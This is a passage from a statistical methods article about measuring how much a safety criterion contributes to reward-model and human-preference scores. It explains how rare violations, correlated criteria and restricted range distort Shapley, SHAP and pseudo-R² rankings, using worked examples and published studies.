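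Safety's pseudo-R² on its own can't exceed 0.01, however strongly people feel about violations, because the criterion separates only 1% of pairs. It would reach 0.01 if the response with the violation lost every time, which would remove all the uncertainty in those pairs. The variance that safety adds to scores has no such limit, because it always grows with the penalty.

### SHAP values divide predictions

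Many machine-learning papers report SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values, which readers can easily confuse with a Shapley division of R². SHAP gives each input a share of the difference between a trained model's prediction for a single case and its average prediction. To rank the inputs, analysts usually average the absolute size of each input's values over all cases. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that these averages don't add up to R², because SHAP divides predictions rather than the model's fit.

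A common version of SHAP treats the inputs as independent and, in a linear model, gives each input a value equal to its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Safety therefore gets −3, the effect per violation, in a pair where only response A commits a violation. It gets 0 in 99% of pairs, so its average absolute value is 0.03.

| Criterion | Shapley value of R² | Share of total | Average absolute SHAP value | Share of total |
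|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.4625 | 63% | 0.80 | 65% |
| Formatting | 0.2375 | 32% | 0.40 | 33% |
| Safety | 0.036 | 5% | 0.03 | 2% |

Safety's share is half as large under SHAP as under dominance analysis. Dominance analysis divides up R², which depends on squared effects and so gives more weight to rare but large effects than SHAP's average of absolute values does.

Verhoeven and colleagues used SHAP to study what reward models memorise. They trained a small neural network to predict how likely a reward model was to pick the response the human had chosen, based on differences between the two responses' properties. For reward models that had not seen the pair in training, the network explained 52% of the variance in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment. SHAP gave each property one value per pair. They combined related properties into blocks, such as politeness and emotion, before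 averaging the absolute values.

They also ranked the blocks within each pair and took the harmonic mean of the ranks, which gives more weight to the pairs where a block ranks near the top. This weighting hardly helps a rare criterion. In the worked example, safety would rank first in nearly all of the 100 informative pairs and third in the other 9,900, for a harmonic mean rank of 2.94 out of 3.

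Another of their comparisons suits safety better. For yes-or-no behaviours, they averaged the SHAP values only over pairs in which just one response showed the behaviour, and compared the pairs where that response was chosen with those where it was rejected. Pairs without a difference no longer dilute the result. Fully or partly complying with the user's request produced the largest gains by this measure. The same calculation in the worked example would recover the 3-point penalty.

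### How correlated criteria split credit

Real lists of criteria often contain several that measure nearly the same thing. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes ArmoRM as a reward model that first predicts 19 separate scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Each score comes from a part of the model called a head. One analysis ran ArmoRM on 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF and found that the head it labelled "safety" had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.86 with those it labelled "honesty", "truthfulness" and "harmlessness". Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had correlations above 0.7.

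Some of the labels behind these figures may be wrong, because ArmoRM's developers list only one head that is plainly about safety and none for harmlessness. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts. If a prompt about a crime lowers several scores for both responses, the scores will correlate more strongly than the within-pair differences that an attribution analysis normally uses. But correlations of this size are plausible for criteria with overlapping definitions, and their effect on a ranking is easy to calculate.

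If the analyst in the worked example adds three exact copies of the safety criterion under other names, each of the four scores 0.009 instead of 0.036. Only the first of them to enter the model adds anything, and each enters first in a quarter of the orders. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) use a similar case in *Feature Importance* to argue that Shapley values can mislead people about correlated variables, since an important variable with enough copies gets a score near zero.

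The copies can be approximate. Suppose the three added criteria correlate at 0.85 with safety and with one another, and the reward model uses none of them.

| Criteria rated | Safety | Each added criterion | All safety-related criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 0.036 | – | 0.036 |
| Safety and three exact copies | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Safety and three criteria correlated at 0.85 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.036 |

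More than half of safety's score goes to criteria that have no effect on the reward. An analyst who added more safety criteria to take safety more seriously would push each of them further down the ranking.

Researchers disagree about whether a variable with no influence on the output should get credit through its correlations. Owen and Prieur defend doing so with an example in which one input is always exactly a million times another. The two inputs get equal Shapley values, and Owen and Prieur consider this reasonable because the output can be calculated from either input alone. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply, in effect, that importance should reflect whether the output depends on a variable. Owen and Prieur's position makes sense for finding out which ratings predict the reward, but Verdinelli and Wasserman have the better argument when the goal is to find out what the reward model penalises,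 because a chatbot in training may produce responses that are honest but unsafe, or safe but dishonest.

Their preferred alternative starts with the drop in explained variance when one criterion is left out of the full regression. They divide this by the part of the criterion's variance that the other criteria can't predict. In the worked example, leaving out safety reduces the explained variance by 0.09, and the unpredictable part of safety's variance is 0.01, so safety scores 9. Helpfulness scores 0.75 / 0.75 = 1, and formatting scores 0.1875 / 0.75 = 0.25. These scores are the squared regression coefficients, and safety now ranks first.

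Adding the three criteria correlated at 0.85 would leave the 9 unchanged but make the estimate less precise, raising the standard error of the safety coefficient from about 0.08 to 0.18. Exact copies would make the measure impossible to calculate. The measure also depends on the units of the ratings, as a coefficient does.

### Grouping near-duplicates

A simpler remedy is to treat related criteria as a single unit. The analyst adds all of them to the regression together or not at all, and the group gets one score. In the table above, the four safety-related criteria would get a combined score of 0.036, which would not depend on how many criteria were in the group. This approach would also suit the ten safety rules that Li and colleagues used.

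Luchman (2015), in *Determining subgroup difference importance with complex survey designs*, grouped predictors this way to find which characteristics best predicted the political party affiliation of 51,969 Americans. Six yes-or-no variables described the kind of area where someone lived, and some had much larger effects than others. As a set, they accounted for 63% of the pseudo-R². But the full model's pseudo-R² was only 0.0073, so even the top-ranked characteristic predicted party affiliation poorly.

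Grouping can also change the scores of criteria outside the group. Suppose the analyst rates formatting twice, as "layout" and "use of headings", and the ratings are identical. Helpfulness now enters before both of them in only a third of orders instead of half, so it gets a third of the shared 0.325. Its score falls from 0.4625 to 0.408. Each formatting criterion scores lower than the single one did, but their combined score rises from 0.2375 to 0.292 just because formatting is listed twice. Grouping the two restores the original scores.

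If the analyst also wants a score for each member, the Owen value provides one. It divides the total among the groups and then each group's score among its members, using Shapley's method both times, as *Shapley Sets* (2023) explains. The analyst should settle the groups before seeing any scores, because an analyst who chooses them afterwards could move a criterion up or down at will. Groups should also be narrow enough to be useful, since a single "safety" group that covers both rudeness and weapons instructions could get most of its score from rudeness.

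### What peer reviewers value

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) applied Shapley values to a setting much like a reward model's training data. Reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rated each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10. The dataset has 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions.

For every subset of the three criteria, the researchers fitted a function that predicts the overall rating. They assumed only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the prediction, not that the prediction is a weighted sum. They then measured each function's error on reviews not used for fitting, and used the reduction in error in place of R². This helps avoid giving credit for chance patterns in the fitting data. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's predictive power, followed by soundness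 and then presentation. Data from the 2025 conference gave similar results.

This careful analysis of a large dataset supports the claim that contribution scores predict overall ratings best. It is weaker evidence that reviewers care least about presentation. Presentation could also rank last because submissions differed less in presentation than in the other criteria, or because well-presented papers also tended to be sound, so the analysis divided the credit between the two criteria.

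Kitch and Shah also found that the criteria interact. One extra point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 points when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 points when they scored 3 or 4. A regression that assumes a weighted sum would give a single coefficient that averages these two effects, and the average would depend on how many strong papers were in the sample.

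An unbalanced sample can distort regression coefficients, and can provably even reverse their ranking. Suppose a project succeeds only if it is both novel and feasible, so that neither quality matters more than the other. If 80% of projects are feasible, 30% are novel and the two qualities are unrelated, a regression gives novelty a coefficient of 0.8 and feasibility 0.3. Novelty looks more important because most projects are already feasible.

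The same could happen with safety. If a reward model penalised dangerous instructions heavily when they were detailed and lightly when they were vague, the estimated effect per violation would depend on the mix of detailed and vague violations in the sample. Even the effect per violation depends on the sample unless the penalty is the same for all violations.

### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

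Papers that use Shapley values often justify them by a theorem. Shapley proved that only one method of dividing a total satisfies four conditions, or axioms. For a division of R², they are:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the R² of the full regression.
- **Symmetry:** two criteria that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a criterion that adds nothing to any subset gets a score of zero.
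- **Additivity:** if the quantity being divided is the sum of two others, each criterion's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

These are sensible rules for dividing up R², but they all take the R² values as given, and those values depend on the sample. If a sample contains no violations, safety adds nothing to any subset of criteria, so the dummy axiom gives it a score of zero no matter how large the penalty is. The stylistic flaw from the previous section lowers the reward by 0.6 points and separates 25% of pairs, so it contributes as much variance as the 3-point violation. If neither is related to the other criteria, the symmetry axiom gives both the same score.

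*Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) describes another set of conditions that leads to the same method. One of them, monotonicity, requires that if a criterion adds at least as much R² in one sample as in another, at every stage and in every order, its score in the first sample is at least as high. A criterion that adds less at every stage because violations are rarer therefore can't get a higher score, even though the reward model is the same. The paper also derives confidence intervals for the scores, which describe the uncertainty from drawing a limited number of cases, not the effect of drawing them from the wrong population.

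Verdinelli and Wasserman question whether the axioms suit statistics. Shapley wrote them for players who could form any team, but most subsets of predictors make poor models. In the worked example, about 84% of formatting's score comes from orders in which it enters before helpfulness, and therefore from regressions that omit the criterion with the largest share of the variance. Verdinelli and Wasserman also doubt that efficiency is a natural requirement, because importance may not add up when criteria interact.

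An analyst who knows how a sample differs from the population of interest can partly correct for the difference by giving some cases more weight than others. Luchman tested this in a simulation with three equally large groups, in which the predictors worked best in the first group. The samples drew 58% of their members from that group. The strongest predictor's average score was 0.121 in the samples without weighting and 0.095 with it, compared with 0.094 in the full population. In the survey of party affiliation, weighting reversed the order of the two lowest-ranked characteristics, though their scores were almost equal. An analyst could use similar weights if a test set contained some prompts that invite harmful answers, but too few of them.

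## Checking how often the safety criterion varied

An analyst can check whether rarity explains a low safety score by counting the pairs in which exactly one response violates the safety criterion. The count takes a few minutes once someone has rated the responses, and it is worth doing before looking at the ranking.

### Why rare violations explain little variance

The violation difference has a variance of $d$, because its square is 1 in a fraction $d$ of pairs and 0 in the rest, and its mean is 0 if the order of the two responses is random. Violations therefore contribute $b^2$, the squared effect per violation, times $d$:

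$$\text{variance from violations} = b^2 d$$

Halving the number of differing pairs halves this quantity, even if the reward model stays the same. Only a very large penalty can compensate. At $d$ = 1%, a violation in the worked example would have to lower the score by 7.7 points for safety to rank above formatting, and by 10.8 points for it to rank above helpfulness. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a 7.7-point penalty beats an otherwise equal one about once in 2,200 comparisons.

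The formula gives safety's full contribution only if violations are unrelated to the other criteria. If a response with a violation typically gains 1 point for helpfulness because it answers a question that the other response declines, its net loss is 2 points. Safety then explains a variance of only 0.04 when it enters the regression first, compared with 0.09 when it enters last.

The differing share is also not the same as the violation rate. If each response commits a violation with probability $q$, and the correlation between the two responses in a pair is $\rho$, then

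$$d = 2q(1-q)(1-\rho)$$

With $q$ = 0.5% and no correlation, $d$ is about 1%, as in the worked example. But when one response to a prompt contains a violation, the other often does too. If 10% of responses contain violations, $d$ is 18% with no correlation and 9% with a correlation of 0.5. A dataset can therefore contain many violations and still have few informative pairs.

### The same reward model at different rates

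The table below shows Shapley values of R² for the same reward model as in the worked example. Only how often the responses differ on safety varies.

| Differing share $d$ | Helpfulness | Formatting | Safety | Rank of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.478 | 0.245 | 0.004 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.463 | 0.238 | 0.036 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.404 | 0.208 | 0.157 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.179 | 0.272 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.248 | 0.127 | 0.483 | 1 |
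| 50% | 0.167 | 0.086 | 0.651 | 1 |

Safety outranks formatting when $d$ exceeds about 6.6%, and helpfulness when it exceeds about 12.8%. At the rates that Movva and colleagues report for complying with harmful requests, safety would rank second in HH-RLHF (9%) and first in PKU-SafeRLHF (27%).

The other columns change too. The helpfulness score falls by almost two-thirds as $d$ rises from 1% to 50%, although the model rewards a helpful response exactly as much in both cases. Someone comparing two reward models on different datasets could easily mistake such a drop for a difference in how strongly the models reward helpfulness.

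Rankings based on SHAP values also depend on $d$. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) calls the average absolute SHAP value "magnitude" and considers it insufficient by itself. In the worked example, this average is $3d$ for violations, so safety would rank above formatting only when $d$ exceeds about 13%, and above helpfulness only when $d$ exceeds about 27%. These thresholds are roughly twice those for dominance analysis.

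A common shortcut overstates the SHAP importance of rare violations. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives that, for a linear outcome, an input's overall SHAP importance is proportional to its coefficient times its standard deviation. That works for comparing inputs whose distributions have the same shape, such as helpfulness and formatting. For rare violations, it would put safety's importance at 30% of helpfulness's (3 × 0.1 against 1 × 1), when the actual figure is under 4% (0.03 against 0.80). The gap arises because SHAP importance depends on the average absolute size of a difference, which for a rare yes-or-no difference shrinks in proportion to $d$, while the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of $d$.

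*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which presents a method for computing SHAP values for tree-based models, warns against combining an effect's size and prevalence in one number. In its example, a model of mortality risk, many medical measurements had low overall importance but mattered greatly for the few people with extreme values. The paper recommends plotting the SHAP value of every case. In the worked example, this plot would show the 100 informative pairs as a small cluster far from zero. Verhoeven and colleagues report several other statistics alongside the average, including how sensitive the prediction is to changes in a property's value. In a linear model, this sensitivity is the coefficient, which doesn't depend on $d$.

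### A ceiling on what choices can show

The limit of 0.01 on safety's pseudo-R² in the worked example follows from a general rule for yes-or-no criteria. The rule comes from McFadden's formula. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this formula is the yes-or-no case of a more general measure of how much uncertainty a model removes.

Suppose the violation is the only criterion in the regression and the order of the responses is random. Without any criteria, the best prediction for each pair is 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. In the pairs that don't differ on safety, the prediction stays at 50% and the uncertainty stays at 1 bit. In the pairs that do differ, the safer response wins a fraction $w$ of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy

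$$h(w) = -w\log_2 w-(1-w)\log_2(1-w)$$

The average uncertainty is now $(1-d) + d\,h(w)$. Pseudo-R² is the fraction of the original 1 bit that the criterion has removed:

$$R^2_{\text{McF}} = d\,\bigl(1-h(w)\bigr)$$

Since $h(w)$ can't be negative, pseudo-R² can't exceed $d$.

| Safer response's win rate $w$ | Uncertainty removed in differing pairs, $1-h(w)$ | Pseudo-R² at $d$ = 1% | Pseudo-R² at $d$ = 25% |
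|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 | 0.00007 | 0.002 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.005 | 0.133 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.009 | 0.230 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.010 | 0.250 |

Safety would score lower if people rejected every violation at $d$ = 1% than if they rejected only 70% of violations at $d$ = 25%. Dividing a published pseudo-R² by $d$ distinguishes these cases. A result near 1 means that people nearly always chose the same way when the responses differed on safety, and a result near 0 means that the criterion hardly predicted their choices.

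The ceiling holds when a criterion is the only one in the regression. If the regression already contains other criteria, adding safety can improve pseudo-R² by somewhat more than $d$. Without safety, the regression may assign a helpful but harmful response a high probability of winning, and correcting that error removes more than 1 bit of loss.

### Refusals and escalations in a clinical study

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) asked whether clinicians' preferences are a good guide to the safety of medical answers. More than 700 clinicians compared pairs of answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each. They picked the better answer and rated both from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers also used text rules to detect refusals and escalations (advice to seek more urgent or expert care). They then fitted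 a separate logistic regression for each group of criteria, using 5,168 pairs.

| Criteria in the regression | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 |
| All of them | 0.731 |

The most obvious explanation for the 0.0002 is that refusals and escalations were rare. Each occurred in roughly 1% to 7% of answers. The range is wide because the paper's breakdowns by question length and by answer length imply different overall rates. These figures don't determine $d$, but 3% to 10% is plausible if a pair counts as differing when only one of its answers refuses or escalates.

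The researchers entered every pair in both orders, so the prediction without criteria is 50% and the formula applies. Dividing 0.0002 by $d$ gives 0.007 if $d$ is 3% and 0.002 if it is 10%, which correspond to win rates of about 55% and 53%. Pseudo-R² has no sign, so these win rates could belong to either the cautious answers or the answers paired with them.

Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the low score. If clinicians had chosen the same kind of answer in 90% of the pairs that differed on the safety criterion, pseudo-R² would have been at least 0.016, about 80 times the reported 0.0002. A 90% win rate could produce a score that low only if about two of the 5,168 pairs differed on the criterion.

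Sampling error doesn't change this conclusion. Two criteria with no effect would reach about 0.0003 by chance in a sample of this size, so the data are compatible with a win rate of exactly 50%. At $d$ = 3%, about 155 pairs would differ, and an estimate of 55% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The win rate could then plausibly be as high as 63%, which is still far from a strong preference.

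These calculations treat refusal and escalation as a single criterion with a single effect, and assume that the text rules worked. Wrongly flagging pairs as different pulls the win rate towards 50%, because the criterion favours neither response in those pairs. But seven out of eight flagged pairs would have to be mistakes to turn a true win rate of 90% into 55%.

### What the clinicians' ratings add

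Accuracy and harmlessness scored much higher partly because answers often differed on them. The study reports how often the chosen answer was rated lower than the rejected one, and how often it was rated no higher. The other figures in this table can be calculated from those two.

| | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer rated higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Equal ratings | 42.0% | 36.9% |
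| Chosen answer rated lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Differing share $d$ | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| Win rate of the higher-rated answer | 93% | 97% |
| $d\,(1-h(w))$ | 0.37 | 0.50 |

In 42% of pairs, the clinician gave both answers the same harmlessness rating, so the choice could not have followed harmlessness, whatever the clinician's priorities. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46% of pairs the chosen answer was no more harmless than the rejected one, and conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but most of those pairs were ties.

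That 93% probably overstates the influence of harmlessness, because the same clinician rated the answers and chose between them, and may have given the preferred answer higher marks for everything. Some tied answers may also have differed in safety, since a five-point scale can miss real differences. Still, when two answers are equally safe, a preference vote carries no information about safety. That is a different problem from a vote for the more dangerous answer, which happened in 4% of pairs.

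The same study shows how much $d$ can vary within one dataset. Clinicians gave a failing harmlessness rating (−1 or −2) to 31.2% of answers in pathology and 1.4% in reproductive health. If failures were independent within pairs, the answers would differ on this yes-or-no criterion in about 43% of pathology pairs and 2.8% of reproductive health pairs. If the safer answer won 93% of these pairs in both specialties, pseudo-R² would be about 0.27 in pathology and 0.018 in reproductive health, even though clinicians would be equally strict in both.

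The scores for accuracy and harmlessness (0.551) and for length, clarity and completeness (0.588) are too close, and overlap too much, to show which group matters more. The three groups' separate scores add up to 1.14, but all the criteria together score only 0.731.

### When opposite effects cancel

A win rate near 50% can conceal strong preferences that point in opposite directions. Clinicians might welcome a refusal when a question asks for something dangerous and resent it when the question is routine. If refusing was safer in half of the differing pairs and answering was safer in the other half, and clinicians always chose the safer response, refusals would win exactly half the time. The regression in the clinical study had separate coefficients for refusal and escalation, so opposite effects of the two could not cancel out, but it could not separate good refusals from bad ones.

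Some evidence suggests that people make this distinction. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). Refusals on ethical grounds won significantly less often than ordinary answers or refusals on technical grounds. Users judged refusals more favourably when the prompt was highly sensitive, for example because it involved illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. These conditions reduced the penalty for refusing but didn't reverse it, so the results support partial cancellation at most.

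HH-RLHF is a clearer case, because its annotators penalised deflecting a question as much as engaging with a violent or illegal request. An analyst who labelled both deflections and refusals as "refusal" would average a 14-point penalty with a 14-point bonus. With the prevalences that Movva and colleagues report, and if no pair had both features, the combined change would be about −6 points, and the pseudo-R² of the combined criterion would be only about a fifth of the sum of the two separate scores.

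Oprea and Bâra (2026) may have run into this problem in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. They found refusals in 72% to 73% of both chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF, and concluded that refusal isn't a strong factor in people's preferences. The almost equal totals do mean that refusing responses won about as often as they lost. But the share of pairs in which only one response refused could still be anywhere from about 1% to 55%, with any mixture of welcome and unwelcome refusals.

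The rate is surprisingly high, possibly because the count covers whole conversations. The chosen and rejected texts share earlier turns, and including those turns would bring the two totals closer together regardless of which responses people preferred. Counting refusals pair by pair, in the final response only and separately for harmful and harmless requests, would show whether this is the reason.

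### What happened when researchers removed a safety contrast

The range of a sample affects every score in an analysis. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for comparing the safety of language models in Norwegian. An auditor model plays the user and probes a target model, and a judge model grades the conversation. The researchers varied the model in each role. The targets came in three sizes, each in a standard version and an "abliterated" version, which had been modified so that it no longer refuses requests.

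They then measured how much of the variation in safety scores came from the choice of target, auditor and judge. They used partial η², which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. They calculated it for all targets, and again for the standard versions alone, which removes the contrast between safe and unsafe models.

| Factor | Partial η², all targets | Partial η², standard targets only | Relative share, all targets | Relative share, standard targets only |
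|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.518 | 0.859 | 60% | 55% |
| Auditor | 0.284 | 0.734 | 22% | 25% |
| Judge | 0.246 | 0.690 | 18% | 20% |

All three scores rose when the abliterated targets were removed, although the $b^2d$ formula suggests that removing the biggest difference between the targets would lower the target's score. The scores could all rise together because partial η² doesn't add up to 1 across factors. Each value depends on how much variation the model leaves unexplained, and that variation must have shrunk relative to every factor.

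A likely reason is that the regression assumed each auditor shifts all targets' scores by the same amount. But stronger auditors lowered the scores of standard targets and barely changed those of abliterated targets, which already scored near the bottom of the scale. A single average shift fitted neither group, so the regression left the difference as unexplained variation.

The last two columns remove this complication. Dividing each partial η² by 1 minus itself gives the factor's variation relative to the unexplained variation, and the columns show these ratios as shares of their total. The target's share fell from 60% to 55%, a small drop in the direction that range restriction would predict. The published figures for the auditor and judge more than doubled, but their variation relative to the target's hardly changed. An analyst who compares scores between samples therefore needs to know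 what is in the denominator as well as how much each criterion varied.

Gautam and colleagues also ran Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that grades conversations on 38 criteria. In their tests, 13 criteria never applied and another eight applied to fewer than 5% of conversations, so more than half had little or no chance of explaining anything. A different set of test scenarios would probably change this result.

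### Graded ratings that bunch near the top

Many analyses rate safety on a scale instead of as a yes-or-no violation. If most responses get 4 or 5 out of 5, the ratings have a small spread. Unlike with a rare violation, though, many pairs may still differ by a point, and those differences can contain plenty of information.

In HH-RLHF, for example, Oprea and Bâra found that most responses, chosen and rejected alike, had toxicity scores close to zero. Yet adding the toxicity score to a reward model that otherwise used only text raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 72% to 78%, a larger gain than from adding length, refusal or similarity to the prompt. The retrained model must have changed its decision in at least 6% of pairs, which a histogram of toxicity scores for single responses would not have shown.

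For a graded criterion, $d$ has to be multiplied by the average squared gap between the ratings in the pairs that differ:

$$\text{variance from a graded criterion} = b^2 \times d \times \text{average squared gap}$$

$d$ can then be reasonably high even when serious violations are scarce. Suppose the two safety ratings differ by one point in 40% of pairs and by four points in 1%. The differing share is 41%, but nearly all of it comes from mild differences. If a one-point gap lowers the reward by 0.1 points and a four-point gap lowers it by 3, a straight-line regression gives a penalty of 0.29 per rating point. It would predict a penalty of 1.1 points for the serious violation, little more than a third of the true penalty.

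The remedy is to add a yes-or-no criterion for serious violations alongside the graded one, and to report $d$ for both. Gautam and colleagues do something similar for whole models. Their judge grades each conversation from 0 to 4, and they report the average separately from the critical rate, which is the share of conversations graded 0. In scenarios about the Norwegian language, the largest version of a model called Borealis had an average 1.6 points out of 100 higher than Google's Gemma 3 of the same size, but its critical rate was also higher, by 3.8 percentage points. Both gaps are small enough that reruns might reverse them, but they show that the average and the critical rate can favour different models.

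### The counts to report first

A reader can interpret a safety score much more easily if the following counts appear before the ranking:

1. The number of pairs in which neither response commits a violation, only A does, only B does, and both do.
2. The safer response's record in the pairs that differ, either as wins and losses or as the average difference in reward.
3. The number of different prompts behind those pairs.
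4. For a graded criterion, the number of pairs at each size of gap.
5. The results of a manual check on a sample of the flagged violations.

For the worked example, the first entry would be about 9,900, 50, 50 and 0 pairs, and the second would be 90 wins and 10 losses for the safer response. The raw numbers matter because a percentage doesn't show how few pairs it may be based on. Winning 90 of 100 pairs is consistent with a true win rate of roughly 82% to 95%, whereas winning 9 of 10 is consistent with about 56% to nearly 100%. If all ten pairs came from the same prompt, even that range would be too narrow.

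The manual check matters most when violations are rare, because even a low error rate can then produce more false alarms than real violations. Suppose that 0.5% of responses commit a violation, and that a language model rater catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless responses. About two-thirds of the flagged responses are then false alarms. These false alarms lower the estimated effect per violation from 3 points to about 1, and safety's variance share from 3.6% to 1.2%. They also raise the measured differing share from 1% to about 3%, which looks like an improvement.

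Sometimes no pair in the sample differs on safety. Software may then drop the criterion or give it a score of zero, and readers can mistake that zero in a results table for a finding. The accurate entry is "not measured", along with the number of pairs examined. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs contain no difference, $d$ is probably below 0.3%. Estimating the penalty then requires a sample in which safety varies more, such as an enriched one, because formulas that project a score to a wider range can't be used when safety doesn't vary in the sample.

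## Correcting an importance score for restricted range

Psychologists who study hiring have long dealt with a similar problem. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts job performance, but can observe performance only in the people it hired. If it hired the applicants with the highest scores, employees' scores vary less than applicants' did, and the test looks like a weaker predictor than it is. In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) calculate that if scores and performance correlate at 0.50 among all applicants, and the employer hires the top-scoring half, the correlation among employees falls to 0.33.

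An extra point on the test still goes with the same gain in performance. The correlation falls because everything else that affects performance, such as motivation or a good manager, varies as much as before and now accounts for a larger share of the differences in performance. Rare violations account for a small share of the variance for the same reason.

Statisticians call this range restriction. According to *Predictive Validity of Selection Procedures* (Pfaffel, 2016), Karl Pearson published formulas to correct for it in 1903, while working on natural selection, and Robert Thorndike presented versions for personnel selection in 1949.

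### Thorndike's Case II formula

Thorndike's Case II is for people selected directly on the predictor. It estimates the correlation $R$ in the unrestricted population from the correlation $r$ in the restricted sample:

$$R=\frac{rU}{\sqrt{1+r^2(U^2-1)}}$$

$U$ is the predictor's standard deviation in the population divided by its standard deviation in the sample. In the hiring example, employees' scores have 60% of the applicants' standard deviation, so $U$ is 1.67, and the formula turns 0.33 back into 0.50. Squaring both sides makes the formula easier to understand:

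$$R^2=\frac{r^2U^2}{(1-r^2)+r^2U^2}$$

The explained part of the variance, $r^2$, grows by a factor of $U^2$, and the unexplained part stays the same. This is correct if the slope (the change in the outcome per unit of the predictor) and the residual variance (the variation that the predictor leaves unexplained) are the same in the sample and the population. Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, points out that the formula can hold even for some relationships that violate both assumptions. It is enough for the ratio of the slope to the residual standard deviation to be the same in both groups.

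In the worked example, violations correlate with the reward at 0.19, ignoring the minus sign, and the violation difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a population where half of all pairs differ on safety, the standard deviation would be √0.5, or 0.71, so $U$ is 7.07. The formula gives $R$ = 0.81 and $R^2$ = 0.65 for that population. The direct calculation, effect² × $d$, gives 4.50 out of a total variance of 6.91, which is also 65%. The two results agree because the example assumes a constant penalty and constant noise.

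The formula can also correct a correlation from a sample that varies more than the population, a case that *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) calls "range enhancement." If an analyst found a correlation of 0.81 in a test set where half the pairs differ on safety, and only 1% of pairs differ in ordinary use, $U$ would be 0.14 and the formula would give a correlation of 0.19 for ordinary use.

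The effect per violation often needs no correction. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) notes that range restriction leaves regression coefficients unchanged if selection is direct or if the predictor has no measurement error. An analyst with the raw data and accurate labels can therefore use the coefficient of −3 to calculate a variance share for any $d$. Thorndike's formula mainly helps readers who have only a published correlation and the standard deviations.

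The correction is simpler for human choices. When a yes-or-no criterion is the only predictor, its pseudo-R² is proportional to $d$, the share of pairs that differ on it, so the analyst can multiply the pseudo-R² by the target share divided by the observed share. Safety's 0.0053 at $d$ = 1% becomes 0.27 at $d$ = 50%, if the safer response still wins 90% of the pairs that differ.

### When the penalty depends on the prompt

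Suppose instead that a violation costs 5 points when the user asked for something harmless, but only 1 point when the user asked for something dangerous, because the reward model also rewards doing what the user asked. If the 100 informative pairs contain 50 of each kind, the regression still gives an average penalty of 3 points. If the total variance also stays at 2.50, the correlation is still 0.19. Thorndike's formula then predicts the same R² of 0.65 for a population where half the pairs differ, but the true R² depends on which violations that population contains.

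| Violations in the target population | Average penalty | True R² | Thorndike's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cost 3 points (original example) | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Half cost 5 points, half cost 1 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| All cost 1 point | 1 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| All cost 5 points | 5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

With an even mix, the slope is the same in the sample and the population, but the residual variance differs because individual penalties are 2 points away from the average. This adds far more unexplained variation when half the pairs contain a violation than when 1% do. If every violation carries a 1-point penalty, the slope differs too, and the formula overstates safety's R² almost fourfold. A test set of requests for dangerous content would look most like this second case.

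Real penalties may well vary in this way, since Pasch found that users judged refusals more favourably when the prompt was highly sensitive. An analyst can check by estimating the penalty separately for each type of prompt. With 50 informative pairs of each type, a gap of 4 points would be unmistakable. But this works only for types of prompt in the sample. If the sample contains no dangerous requests, the analyst cannot learn from it that the penalty for refusing them is smaller.

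### Indirect restriction and labelling error

Employers usually hire on interviews and qualifications rather than on the test a researcher wants to evaluate. The researcher gives the test later, to the people who were hired. Their scores have a narrower range than applicants' scores only because the test correlates with what the employer used. This is indirect range restriction, and *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) shows that Case II corrects too little for it.

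The constant-slope assumption fails because of measurement error. An employer who hires on interviews may select people with more ability, which narrows the real differences among employees. But the employer can't select people who will be lucky on a test they haven't taken, so the random errors in test scores stay the same size. In the data that Hunter and colleagues analysed, from 425 studies of a US government aptitude test, real differences accounted for 81% of the variance in scores among applicants, compared with 57% among employees. A noisier predictor has a flatter slope, so the slope is flatter among employees than among applicants.

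Their remedy is to correct for measurement error before correcting for range:

1. Start with the observed correlation between test scores and performance ratings, 0.26.
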